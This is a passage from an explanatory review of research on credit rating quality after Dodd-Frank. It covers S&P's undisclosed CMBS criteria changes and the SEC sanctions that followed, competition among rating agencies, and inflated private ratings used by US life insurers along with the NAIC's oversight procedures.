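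The studies' different baselines are a more likely reason for their disagreement than deHaan's choice of July 2009 as the end of the crisis. He got similar results when he moved that date to the day Dodd-Frank became law. He compared the later ratings with the calm years before the crisis, while Dimitrov and colleagues used a period that included it. In deHaan's figures for outstanding ratings, the adjusted odds of a false warning rose during the crisis. The two models also use different controls.

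The rank-ordering result is the most useful, because an agency cannot improve it by lowering all its ratings. The improvement in missed defaults is weaker evidence. The 27.1% comes from 303 observations that count each bond separately for each agency, so a few large companies with many bonds could account for most of it. The sample that starts in 2006 contained no missed defaults, which suggests that most of the improvement came before Dodd-Frank.

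The improvement may have little to do with the act. deHaan attributes it to public criticism and regulatory pressure in general, and notes that corporate ratings also improved after the scandals of 2002, which was before Congress eased the rules for suing agencies. Dimitrov and colleagues found more false warnings in those same years after 2001, so a single episode can look like progress or excessive caution, depending on the measure.

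### Did investors stop listening?

Ratings improved in quality, but lenders did not immediately go back to relying on them. deHaan studied 4,022 loans and found that before the crisis, a rating one notch higher was associated with an interest margin about 12% lower. After the crisis, the difference was about 3%. Lenders also became slightly less likely to write contracts in which the interest rate changes with the borrower's rating.

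Dimitrov and colleagues attribute investors' weaker response to downgrades to ratings becoming less informative. deHaan thinks the agencies' failures on mortgage securities had damaged trust in their corporate ratings as well. The link between ratings and loan margins supports his explanation, because it began to recover in mid-2011 and had weakened less for Fitch, which was blamed less for the mortgage ratings. If Dodd-Frank had made ratings less informative, lenders would have had no obvious reason to start relying on them again while the law stayed the same.

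It is not even clear that bond investors reacted less. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015), in *The New Rules of the Rating Game*, examined 4,332 downgrades between 2003 and 2014 and kept the crisis separate from the years before it:

| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | Before the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial companies | 0.71% | 1.12% |
| Financial companies | 0.59% | 0.31% |

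For non-financial companies, the market reaction to downgrades was stronger after the act than before the crisis. It was strongest during the crisis, which Dimitrov and colleagues had included in their "before" period, so much of the decline they measured could be due to the end of the crisis. Markets also tended to anticipate downgrades before the crisis but not after the act, which suggests that ratings had become less stale.

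Other results from Jankowitsch and colleagues fit the idea of lopsided penalties. Investors increasingly anticipated upgrades, as they would if agencies had become reluctant to grant them. Downgrades of financial companies also became less informative. These companies are harder to assess, and one theory predicts that agencies will spend less on researching complicated debt once regulators stop rewarding high ratings.

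Dodd-Frank removed many of those rewards, so it is hard to attribute anything that happened after 2010 to liability alone. Before the crisis, bond prices fell further when a downgrade moved a bond into speculative grade, but this extra drop almost disappeared after the act. *The Game Changer*, a study of new corporate bonds, found that companies with ratings near the speculative-grade boundary also became less likely to buy a third rating, usually from Fitch. A third rating is less useful when fewer rules depend on whether a bond is speculative grade.

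### Disagreements between agencies

Ainsworth, Huang and Svec, in *The Causes and Consequences of Split Credit Ratings*, found that S&P and Moody's gave different ratings to 52% of new bonds before the act and 58% after it. If both agencies had simply lowered their ratings by a similar amount, they should have disagreed about as often as before.

The increase was much larger, at 15 to 20 percentage points, for bonds at or above the edge of investment grade if the company had not recently announced earnings when it sold them, or if its shares were harder to trade. Agencies have less public information about such bonds. Ainsworth and colleagues think that each agency began to do more of its own research so that it could defend its rating in court, and that this separate research led to different conclusions. That would support the disciplining hypothesis. But the agencies could also have disagreed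 more because both were guessing more, and the frequency of split ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Before the Dodd-Frank Act, investors treated a split-rated bond almost as if only the lower rating counted, and demanded 0.23 percentage points more interest than on a comparable bond whose ratings matched. Afterwards the premium fell to 0.12 points, and the price was closer to what the average of the two ratings would imply. On a $500 million bond, the difference saves the issuer about $550,000 a year. The change is some evidence that investors did not consider the higher rating worthless, although the removal of ratings from regulations may also have made the lower one matter less.

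Ainsworth and colleagues also cite a study by Toscano, which found that issuer-paid ratings were lower than investor-paid ones after the act. The economy alone is therefore less likely to explain the stricter ratings, since both kinds of agency were rating companies in the same recovery.

### Companies that borrowed less

Stricter ratings can affect the companies being rated as well as investors. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues, 2018) compared companies with low ratings, for which another downgrade would be expensive, with similar companies that had no rating. Changes in the economy should have affected both groups, but only the rated companies faced more cautious agencies. After the act, the low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment significantly more than the unrated ones.

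Sharma and colleagues call this cutback an unintended consequence of regulating the agencies, and report that neither the financial crisis nor a shortage of credit explains it. Their interpretation relies on Dimitrov and colleagues' claim that downgrades became more likely regardless of a company's true credit quality. Later work has weakened that claim more than any other part of the study. If low-rated companies had been borrowing too cheaply because agencies were too generous, some of the cutback was a sensible correction. But if agencies were warning about sound companies to protect themselves, the law harmed some businesses that had nothing to do with the mortgage failure.

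## Commercial mortgage ratings after the reforms

Rating agencies had failed worse on structured finance than they ever had on corporate bonds, so stricter corporate ratings do not show that structured finance ratings had improved. After 2008, banks still sold commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which closely resemble the failed home-loan deals, and issuers still chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

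Agencies had inflated commercial mortgage ratings before the crisis too. Stanton and Wallace, in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009*, examined deals from 1996 to 2008 and found that the loans hardly changed and that defaults stayed in line with those of the 1970s and 1980s. They blame the market's collapse mainly on agencies that let the junior tranches, which absorb losses before the "safe" ones, shrink too far. The agencies therefore have a weaker case for blaming an unforeseen fall in loan quality here than they did with home loans.

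### The ratings S&P withdrew in 2011

The events after the crisis concern conduit/fusion deals, which S&P defines as pools of at least 40 loans, spread across regions and property types, that may include a few large loans. In June 2009, S&P published stricter criteria under which a standard pool needed a 19% cushion below its AAA tranches. Many in the industry thought the criteria too conservative.

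One important input to S&P's model was the debt service coverage ratio, a property's yearly cash flow divided by its yearly loan payments. The model counted a loan as a default if the ratio was below 1 and the loan exceeded the property's value. The payments could be the actual ones or higher, hypothetical ones that imitated bad times. For offices, the 2009 criteria listed yearly payments of 8.25% of the loan.

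Suppose an office building earns $750,000 a year and its owner pays 6% a year on a $10 million loan.

| Payments assumed | Yearly amount | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the 2009 criteria (8.25%) | $825,000 | 0.91 |
| Actual (6%) | $600,000 | 1.25 |
| Average of the two (7.125%) | $712,500 | 1.05 |

The building cannot cover its loan with the listed payments, but it can with the average. According to the legal blog SEC Actions, S&P's CMBS group switched to such an average in 2010, after its conduit/fusion business had declined. The switch lowered predicted defaults, which reduced the cushion and left the issuer with more AAA debt to sell.

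S&P did not mention the switch in its reports to investors on eight deals between February and July 2011. On seven of them, the switch reduced the cushion by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points, or 25% to 55%, according to the SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2018).

In July 2011, investors asked why S&P had given a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with a cushion of only 14.5% against losses. S&P reviewed its calculations and withdrew its preliminary ratings on two deals, one of them a $1.5 billion sale by Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. Debtwire's *Shaky CMBS market rattled by S&P ratings snafu* (2011) reported that analysts feared for a market that was only beginning to recover. The Goldman deal stalled for weeks, and issuers did not hire S&P to rate another conduit/fusion deal for over a year.

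So far, events had matched the reputation argument. Investors noticed the thin cushion against losses before any loan had defaulted, and S&P lost issuers' business. But S&P then had a strong reason to win them back.

### The new criteria and the Great Depression

S&P published new criteria in September 2012, after receiving more than 300 responses from the property industry, according to GlobeSt's *S&P Streamlines CMBS Rating Criteria* (2012). The target cushion for a typical AAA tranche was about 20%, which looked slightly stricter than the old 19%. S&P had supported this target with a June article estimating that commercial mortgages would lose about 20% on average in conditions like the Great Depression.

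The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) describes how S&P reached that number. The senior employee who did the research first calculated losses of more than 50%, and wrote in his notes that he was "not sure of justification" for 20%. His completed analysis put losses at about 29.5%. After discussions with the group that rated the deals, he left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve, many of which had the worst losses, and his results then supported 20%.

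The study also included loans made as early as 1900, many of which had escaped the Depression, and discounted the losses, contrary to industry practice. The article did not adequately disclose any of this. Its author complained privately that it had become a "sales pitch". But in a later self-evaluation he praised his part in it and wrote about balancing the best theoretical solution against "the best business solution".

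The 20% target was also inaccurate. Eight deals in S&P's own tests had the debt ratios that it called typical. Their AAA cushions ranged from 14.8% to 21.3% and averaged 18.8%. Six of the eight were less diversified than S&P's typical deal, and would have had smaller cushions if they had been as diversified as that deal.

### The SEC's orders of January 2015

On January 21, 2015, the SEC (2015) announced three settled orders against S&P, its first enforcement actions against a major rating agency.

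| Conduct | Did S&P admit it? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Rating conduit/fusion deals in 2011 by a different method from the one it described | Yes, the facts | $35 million penalty, return of $6.2 million plus interest, and a one-year suspension |
| Publishing the Depression article and an inaccurate description of the 2012 criteria | No | $15 million penalty, and retraction of the article |
| Monitoring old RMBS ratings from 2012 to 2014 with a looser assumption than its published one | No, but S&P reported it to the SEC | $1 million penalty |

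S&P paid more than $58 million to the SEC and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. The following month it agreed to pay about 18 times that combined amount to settle the Justice Department's case over its pre-crisis ratings.

The SEC is not allowed to regulate rating methods, so its orders penalized S&P for false descriptions, poor records and weak internal controls rather than for ratings that were too high. S&P could legally have used the same looser method if it had told investors and followed its own procedures. The requirement for effective internal controls came from Dodd-Frank and had taken effect only months before S&P changed its method.

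The suspension barred S&P from rating new conduit/fusion deals for a year. GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?* predicted little effect, because S&P's market share had already fallen by a factor of ten since 2007. FindKnowDo's *S&P Settles Charges with SEC Regarding Fraudulent Misconduct in CMBS Ratings* points out that the ban also didn't cover single-borrower deals, where S&P had a much stronger position. A similar ban would have cost one of the market leaders far more.

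### Different ratings for the same tranche

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's rating of each tranche with the ratings Moody's or Fitch gave the same tranche, much as Jiang and colleagues had done with corporate bonds. This comparison ruled out safer deals as the explanation for any increase in S&P's ratings after 2012.

Their main sample contains 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014, of which S&P rated 32. Before July 2011, S&P agreed with its rivals on every fusion tranche that they both rated. Afterwards its ratings were higher on average:

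| Group of tranches | Rise in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 notches |
| Without those that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 |
| From issuers with a large market share | 0.14 |
| From issuers with a small market share | 0.03 (not significant) |
| In large deals | 0.11 |
| In small deals | 0.04 (not significant) |

The second row is the most informative, because no agency can rate a tranche above AAA. A rise of 0.23 notches is equivalent to raising almost one tranche in four by one notch. A general shift in S&P's view of commercial property should also have changed its ratings of other kinds of CMBS, where it had not lost its business, but those ratings did not change significantly relative to its rivals'.

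The results for large issuers and large deals fit the idea that S&P was courting its most valuable clients. But the estimates for smaller issuers and deals are too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect, so the comparison adds little evidence for that idea.

S&P won back some of its business after the lockout. Relative to its rivals, its share of fusion deals was 70 percentage points below its pre-lockout level during the lockout and 43 points below that level afterwards. In the published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), Baghai and Becker conclude that S&P's partial recovery coincided with an easing of its standards compared with other agencies. In the earlier draft, they noted that S&P might also have changed its prices or contract terms.

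Rating shopping is another possible explanation. After the 2011 embarrassment, issuers might have hired S&P only when S&P's preliminary view was clearly the most favourable. S&P's published ratings would then have risen relative to its rivals' even if its average standard had not changed. The published ratings alone cannot show whether this happened or S&P deliberately loosened its standard, but investors would get inflated ratings either way.

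The comparison also misses any loosening that the agencies share. Agreement shows that no agency is more generous than the others, but all of them may be too generous. S&P used its undisclosed method to rate three of the fusion deals from the period of perfect agreement. It had departed from its own published standard and still gave the same ratings as its rivals.

### New competitors and old ones

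New agencies also put pressure on standards. Several entered structured finance after the crisis, when the established agencies had very poor reputations. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that the entrants gave higher ratings than the incumbents, especially to interest-only tranches, which receive part of the pool's interest but no principal.

Flynn and Ghent also asked whether the newcomers changed the incumbents' behaviour. Strict incumbents lose issuers to other agencies, which could hide any effect of competition, so Flynn and Ghent used measures of market share that did not depend on the incumbents' ratings. They found "suggestive evidence" that incumbents became more generous in the types of product where entrants gained ground. Incumbents' ratings were also higher where there was more rating shopping.

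These results resemble Becker and Milbourn's findings on Fitch and corporate bonds, but they compare agencies and products and do not show that standards returned to those of 2006. In *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* (2019), Chu and Rysman modelled how CMBS agencies compete for issuers' business. They found a substantial bias in the issuers' favour before the crisis and a smaller one afterwards. Commercial pressure evidently still affected ratings after the reforms, but less than before. Baghai and Becker also allow for the optimistic reading that short-term commercial interests have only a modest impact.

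### Did S&P have analytical reasons?

Agencies say they change criteria because their analysis has improved. The best support for this comes from *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), in which the SEC's lawyers accused the former head of S&P's CMBS group of fraudulently concealing a switch to more issuer-friendly criteria. After a nine-day hearing, an administrative judge dismissed the fraud charges. Duka had changed the criteria, but he found "no evidence she did so for a commercial purpose", only a belief that the change was analytically justified. He did find her negligent for failing to make sure investors were told, and fined her $7,500.

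The stricter payments in the 2009 criteria also had a weak basis. A committee worked them out on a whiteboard, and the judge concluded that it chose them on little more than a general feeling that they seemed right. The criteria were unclear about whether analysts had to use them for real deals. Duka's case went back for a new hearing after a Supreme Court ruling on how the SEC appointed its judges, and she settled in 2018. The final order repeated the finding of negligence and the $7,500 penalty, and made no finding about her motive.

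Inside Mortgage Finance's *Revised Rating Criteria Would Lower Credit Enhancement for Some CMBS Deals* reports that S&P expected the 2012 criteria to leave three quarters of conduit deals unaffected and to cause downgrades as well as upgrades. This also counts in the criteria's favour, because an agency interested only in pleasing issuers would have avoided the downgrades. The Depression study is harder to defend, because its author found that the evidence pointed to a larger cushion and then changed the analysis.

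Rating criteria can become lenient even when analysts are sincere. If analysts make honest changes in both directions, the agency will gain business when a change shrinks cushions and lose it when a change enlarges them. Managers who keep the changes that seem to work will then drift towards leniency without anyone deciding to inflate a rating.

A record of few defaults can also encourage this drift. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*, published after S&P's return to conduit deals in early 2016, reports that Moody's accepted larger loans relative to property values in single-borrower deals because such deals had historically had a low default rate. That is a legitimate reason, but a few good years had also made subprime loans look safer than they were.

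### Why the losses took so long to appear

The performance tables that Dodd-Frank required could not have settled these arguments at the time. The new format took effect only in 2015. When Baghai and Becker checked in 2016, none of the fusion deals from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted. Many commercial mortgages require most of the principal to be repaid in a single payment at the end, often after ten years, so problems may appear only when the owner has to refinance. The first ten-year table that could include the deals S&P rated in late 2012 covered the decade ending in December 2022.

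Even then, the effect would have been too small to see. In S&P's figures for companies, the three-year default rate rises from 0.91% at BBB to 4.17% at BB, three notches lower, or about 1.7 times per notch. Ratings a quarter of a notch too high would therefore raise a 0.91% default rate to about 1.03%, which is less than one extra default among 500 tranches. The CMBS table also combines conduit deals with other types, and new deals with old ones.

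With the individual rating histories, researchers could detect unusually generous ratings about a year after a deal, but they would still need data on losses to find out which agency was right.

Losses on commercial mortgages have begun to appear. In its January 2025 report, the SEC staff noted that many loans made in 2013 and 2014 were coming due when interest rates were higher and offices emptier. Rating agencies told the staff that they had toughened their stress assumptions and downgraded securities, and that some loans had defaulted. They expected the delinquency rate to peak in the high single digits if interest rates fell and there was no serious recession.

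A downturn of that size tests some ratings much more than others. Suppose 9% of a pool defaults and investors recover 40% of what those borrowers owe, so the pool loses 5.4%. In a 2008 deal that Baghai and Becker describe, the lowest AAA tranche had a cushion of 14.75% and the BBB- tranche 4.5%, so only the BBB- investors of the two would lose money, and they would lose part of it. Because S&P says that AAA debt should survive a depression, full repayment of AAA tranches in such a downturn would not show that its 2012 standard was strict enough.

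The middle tranches, where S&P was most generous compared with its rivals, offer a fairer test. If S&P's higher ratings reflected better analysis, the tranches that received them should have performed as well as tranches that every agency gave the same rating as S&P. If they lost more, S&P was too generous. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

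## Private ratings bought for US life insurers

Investors could question S&P's commercial mortgage ratings in 2011 because S&P had shown them the ratings. An agency gives a private letter rating only to the paying party and to those it authorizes, so very few people see it. US life insurers held $481 billion of privately rated debt in 2025, up from $46 billion in 2018. *Institutional Investor* takes these figures from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School.

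Much of this debt is private credit, meaning loans and bonds that a company sells directly to a few lenders. Such a company has little use for a published rating and may not want competitors to read about its finances. But insurers usually want a rating on any debt they buy, because regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold.

The three largest agencies do little of this work. They rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialized agencies rose from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures in the same article. Callahan cites SEC figures showing that small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

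### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

A life insurer must hold capital against each bond it owns, and more capital against riskier ones. States set the requirement, and the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, coordinates it. The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can assess a bond itself, but it usually just translates an agency's rating into a regulatory grade, and it gives private ratings the same weight as public ones.

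Until the end of 2021, the regulatory scale had only six steps. Insurers had to hold the same capital against every bond rated from AAA to A-, so they could buy the riskiest bonds within a step and earn more interest without holding more capital. The NAIC then expanded the scale to 20 steps. The table shows the basic capital requirement for $100 million of bonds, before adjustments for diversification.

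| Rating | Capital before the reform | Capital after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Since the reform, a higher rating saves an insurer money at nearly every notch on the scale, compared with only five points before. For example, if an agency rates a bond BB+ instead of BB-, the insurer now saves $2.87 million, where it used to save nothing. Some savings fell, and moving from BB+ to BBB now saves about half of the $3.2 million it used to.

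### Why investor payment would not help

Critics of the issuer-pays model usually assume that investors want accurate ratings. S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers in 1974, which suggests that the investors who had paid for them before were content with stricter ratings. Those investors used ratings to judge risk, whereas a large insurer can judge a bond's risk with its own analysts and needs the rating mainly for its regulator.

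For example, if $100 million of bonds have a private rating of BBB while the market regards them as BB+, the insurer earns the interest of BB+ bonds but sets aside about $1.5 million instead of $3.15 million. It can pay the difference to its owners or use it to sell more policies.

The conflict is therefore the same whether the issuer, the insurer or the underwriter pays, because all three can benefit from a generous rating. KBRA discloses that it collects fees from all of them. Having an independent board assign the agency for each rating, as Senator Franken proposed for structured finance, would address the problem more directly, because neither the borrower nor the insurer could choose the agency.

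The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller rating agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings. It said this pressure could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness", according to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025).

Insurers have some reason to be cautious, because they often hold bonds for years and take the first losses. Massachusetts Mutual has private ratings on 24% of its rated credit portfolio. It says its private credit investments have consistently outperformed public alternatives, but a good investment can still be rated too high.

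### Did the 2021 reform cause the growth?

Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether insurers bought privately rated bonds to limit the reform's effect on their capital charges in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*. They used the holdings of 772 life insurers from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024. For each insurer, they calculated how much the new scale would raise the capital charge on the bonds it already owned. Insurers with many bonds at the bottom of the old steps faced the largest increases, so they had the most to gain from higher ratings.

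These insurers bought more privately rated debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average charge (0.16 percentage points) raised the share of privately rated bonds in an insurer's portfolio by 0.77 percentage points, compared with an average starting share of 1.57%. The effect was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare.

Judging by their ratings, the portfolios of the most affected insurers also became safer after the reform, but about half of that improvement disappears when Gschossmann and colleagues correct for the inflation they found in private ratings.

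Even so, the reform explains only a small part of the boom. The researchers estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand for debt that was privately placed (sold without a public offering) and privately rated. That is about 8% of the privately rated bonds life insurers held at the end of 2024. The researchers compared insurers with one another, so their estimate would leave out any effect the reform had on all insurers equally.

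Drexler and Polacek (2026) ran a similar test at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in *Market Knows Best*, using insurers' portfolios from 2017, when the NAIC disclosed the planned charges. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, those with the most to lose from the charges already held more privately rated debt in 2018. The difference peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Drexler and Polacek suggest that closer supervision had made inflated ratings harder to get. But total holdings of this debt kept growing, so less affected insurers may instead have caught up.

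Private ratings are especially common at insurers owned by investment firms. According to the Financial Times article *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, they cover 36% of the portfolio at Blackstone's Everlake and 24% at Apollo's Athene. But Gschossmann and colleagues found that the use of private ratings grew among insurers of every size, and Massachusetts Mutual, which also uses them, is not owned by an investment firm.

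### The comparison that regulators withdrew

The NAIC could check private ratings because its valuation office had already assessed some of the same bonds. In 2024 its analysts published a comparison of 109 securities that had moved from the office's grades to private ratings in 2023. About 97% of them received a better grade, and the average gap was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). Three notches is the distance from BB to BBB. A similar comparison for 2020 found a gap of 2.375 notches.

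The sample was not random, however, because an insurer that dislikes the office's grade can ask an agency for another opinion and use it only if it is higher. Nearly every grade that changes will therefore rise, even if no agency is biased. The comparison is strong evidence that insurers shop for ratings but weaker evidence that agencies are lenient, since the office might also have been too strict.

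If the office's grades were right, insurers held too little capital against these bonds, whether the gap arose because the agencies were lenient or because insurers picked the most favourable opinion. Only later losses could show whose grades were better, and the comparison did not cover them.

On May 15, 2025, the NAIC removed the report from its website. NAIC (2025) said the report needed "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented" and that people could misconstrue or misuse the information. It did not identify any errors. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, the industry had objected to the report, and the NAIC had not published a new version as of June 2026.

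### Write-downs and defaults

Li, Oh and Ricciardi compared how privately and publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade performed after insurers bought them. They counted "other-than-temporary impairments", the write-downs an insurer records when it does not expect a bond to regain its value. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to have one, although agencies downgraded them less often. Impairment rates were below 1%, but the years studied were fairly calm, so the results are little guide to how the bonds would do in a recession.

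The researchers then expressed the gap in rating notches. They measured how much more common write-downs become as ratings fall among publicly rated bonds. By that measure, the extra write-downs on privately rated bonds were equivalent to a drop of two or three notches. They estimated that life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if every private rating were two notches lower.

Drexler and Polacek instead tracked defaults until 2025 in a sample of bonds and asset-backed securities that insurers bought from 2020 to 2024. They treated a security as in default if an insurer reported it in the lowest regulatory grade, which covers ratings of CC and below.

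| Rating when bought | Privately rated: defaults | Publicly rated: defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 34 (0.88%) | 53 (0.17%) |
| Speculative grade | 30 (1.32%) | 119 (1.65%) |
| All | 64 (1.04%) | 172 (0.46%) |

If privately rated investment-grade securities had defaulted as often as publicly rated ones, there would have been about seven defaults instead of 34. But the table counts securities, not borrowers, so a few failed companies with several bonds each could account for many of the 34.

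Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated securities had a default rate 0.5 percentage points higher than other securities, after controlling for ratings and other features. They equate this to a one-notch difference in rating. In the safer half of the sample, rated about BBB+ or higher, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches.

These conversions are rough because the default rate changes much more per notch at some points on the scale than at others. In the S&P figures that Drexler and Polacek use, the three-year default rate rises from 0.51% at BBB to 1.17% at BBB-, so half a percentage point is a little less than one notch there. But the rate at A+ is 0.16%, and adding half a percentage point would take a bond past BBB, four notches lower.

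The two studies also differ on which private ratings are too high. The Columbia results are strongest for speculative-grade bonds, while the Chicago study found no excess defaults among those bonds and a large excess among safer ones. The results may differ because write-downs and defaults are different events and both are rare. For now, the evidence that private ratings are too high on average is stronger than the evidence about which ones are.

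### The agencies' objections

KBRA and Morningstar both say that they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. Morningstar called the Columbia study "severely flawed" and objected that it treats all agencies alike. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) published a longer reply for KBRA, which earns fees from private ratings. Several of their objections are sound:

- **Write-downs are not defaults.** This is true, and an insurer has some discretion over when to record one. But the Chicago study, published three months later, used a measure much closer to default and still found a gap.
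- **The study ignores the size of losses.** It counts a $1 write-down the same as one of several million dollars. This matters because 42% of privately rated debt has collateral, against 25% of publicly rated debt, according to Gschossmann and colleagues. Investors may therefore recover more after a default. The Chicago default counts have the same weakness.
- **The capital estimate stretches the evidence.** The researchers lowered every private rating by two notches, although their strongest results came from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings. The Chicago results make it more plausible that investment-grade ratings are also too high, but they do not support a uniform two notches.
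- **The data do not identify the agencies.** If one agency gave most of the bad ratings, the average is unfair to the others. Insurers' filings show that a rating is private but not who issued it. The agencies know their own records, though, and could answer this objection by publishing separate default rates for their private and public ratings.

KBRA also rejects the study's suggestion that agencies active in private ratings have less experienced analysts. It points out that the older agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the mortgage crisis.

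Its least convincing argument is that the capital shortfall is trivial. Cox and colleagues compare a figure of $4 billion with life insurers' $753 billion of capital, of which it is about 0.5%. But the shortfall is in required capital, so it should be compared with the amount insurers are required to have. By KBRA's own numbers, the industry's ratio of actual to required capital would fall from 868% to 830%, which means the requirement would rise by about 4.6%.

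The industry as a whole could absorb that increase because it holds far more capital than the minimum, but the increase would matter more to some insurers. Private ratings cover about 12% of the industry's bonds and three times that share of Everlake's. If Everlake's bonds and other risks resembled the industry average, its capital requirement would rise by roughly 14%.

### Secrecy, illiquidity or the choice of agency

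Privately rated bonds pay more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Drexler and Polacek estimate the gap at 1.26 percentage points after controlling for maturity, industry and other features. The interest gap between A- and BBB- bonds was about as large, so investors seem to treat private ratings as three notches too high.

But investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell. To measure this, Drexler and Polacek studied how prices responded when insurers sold large amounts of a bond. They estimated that selling all of the industry's holdings of an issue would raise a privately rated bond's yield by an extra 0.47 percentage points, though 0.11 points of that estimate was not statistically significant. A default risk about one notch higher could add a similar amount, since yields on BBB and BBB- bonds differed by 0.57 points. Attributing the whole gap to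 inflated ratings would therefore greatly overstate the inflation.

The gap also depends heavily on the type of debt:

| Type of debt | Extra yield with a private rating |
|---|---|
| Publicly issued bonds | 2.22 points |
| Privately placed bonds | 0.59 |
| Publicly issued asset-backed securities | 0.58 |
| Privately placed asset-backed securities | 0.16 (not significant) |

Most privately rated debt is privately placed, and the gap for that debt is fairly small. Much of the 1.26-point average gap comes from an unusual group of bonds that companies sold publicly but had rated privately.

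Gschossmann and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the rating by comparing bonds from the same company in the same year. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.94 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones, after controls for collateral, maturity and private placement. Their yields were not significantly different, so investors did not seem to consider them safer. When a bond switched between a public and a private rating, its charge was 1.76 percentage points lower with the private one.

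These averages must come mainly from bonds near or below the investment-grade cutoff. An A- bond has a charge of only 1.02%, so no private rating could lower it by 1.94 points. The researchers' estimate that private ratings save insurers $7 billion to $8 billion in basic charges applies the average reduction to every privately rated bond, so it is probably too high. Also, only about 0.1% of publicly rated bonds move to a private rating in a year, and a company has most reason to switch when it expects a better rating.

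Insurers' purchases after the reform also suggest that they wanted private ratings, not just illiquid debt. The most affected insurers bought more privately rated bonds, including publicly issued ones, but did not shift in the same way towards private placements with public ratings.

This evidence does not prove that secrecy makes analysts lenient. Private ratings come mostly from smaller agencies, so any leniency could come from the agency rather than the secrecy. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bonsall and colleagues that found an optimistic bias at Egan-Jones. The best test would compare private and public ratings by the same agency, but researchers cannot do this with filings that omit the agency's name.

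Secrecy probably does more to hide inflated ratings from outsiders than to cause the inflation, since the mortgage ratings of 2006 were inflated even though they were public. Inflated private ratings may not mislead the bonds' buyers either. Drexler and Polacek found that once they controlled for a bond's yield, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults, which means that investors had priced the risk about right, but the capital rules still used the rating.

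### The power to overrule a rating

Since 2022, insurers have had to give the valuation office a report explaining each private rating, although the NAIC did not penalize missing reports until 2024. An insurer without a report must now submit the bond to the office for review or accept a grade equivalent to CCC, which carries a capital charge of 23.8%.

On August 29, 2024, an NAIC committee went further and adopted a procedure for overruling ratings, as Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* reports. The 2006 act prevents the SEC and the states from regulating how agencies rate debt, but the NAIC is only deciding which ratings to use. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, describe the procedure:

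1. A state regulator or a member of the office's staff flags a rating that seems unreasonable. If a committee of specialists agrees, it puts the security under review.
2. The office asks every insurer that owns the security for information. They have 45 days to answer and can get 45 more.
3. The office analyses the security, and the committee chooses its own grade. It can continue only if that grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
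4. A group of state regulators hears from the office and the insurer, which can bring the agency along, and then votes.
5. If the regulators reject the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating if there is one. Otherwise the office's grade applies.

The three-notch threshold is very high. The average gap in the withdrawn comparison was 2.74 notches, so the committee could not have changed a typical rating in that sample. It could never change a rating that was only two notches too high, even though such an error can cut the capital an insurer needs for a bond by more than half, as when a BB+ bond is rated BBB. The last step also gives insurers a reason to buy a spare rating.

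The NAIC expects to use the procedure only in "the most egregious circumstances". A case-by-case review could hardly cover more than these, because the office received 8,229 filings with private ratings in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. The procedure was due to start in January 2026. Drexler and Polacek treat it as having started then, but KBRA says it was delayed.

### Checking the agencies themselves

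The NAIC also plans to evaluate each agency as a whole. It currently accepts ratings from any agency that is registered with the SEC and applies, and Sonnichsen and colleagues admit that regulators are "relying on them with no oversight". Under the plan, the NAIC could bar agencies with persistent problems.

This could work much better than individual challenges. An average bias of one or two notches is too small to overturn any single rating, but it would show up across hundreds of them. Unlike the academic researchers, the NAIC can also see which agency rated each bond, because the explanatory reports come from the agencies. It could match those reports with insurers' write-downs and compare the agencies' records.

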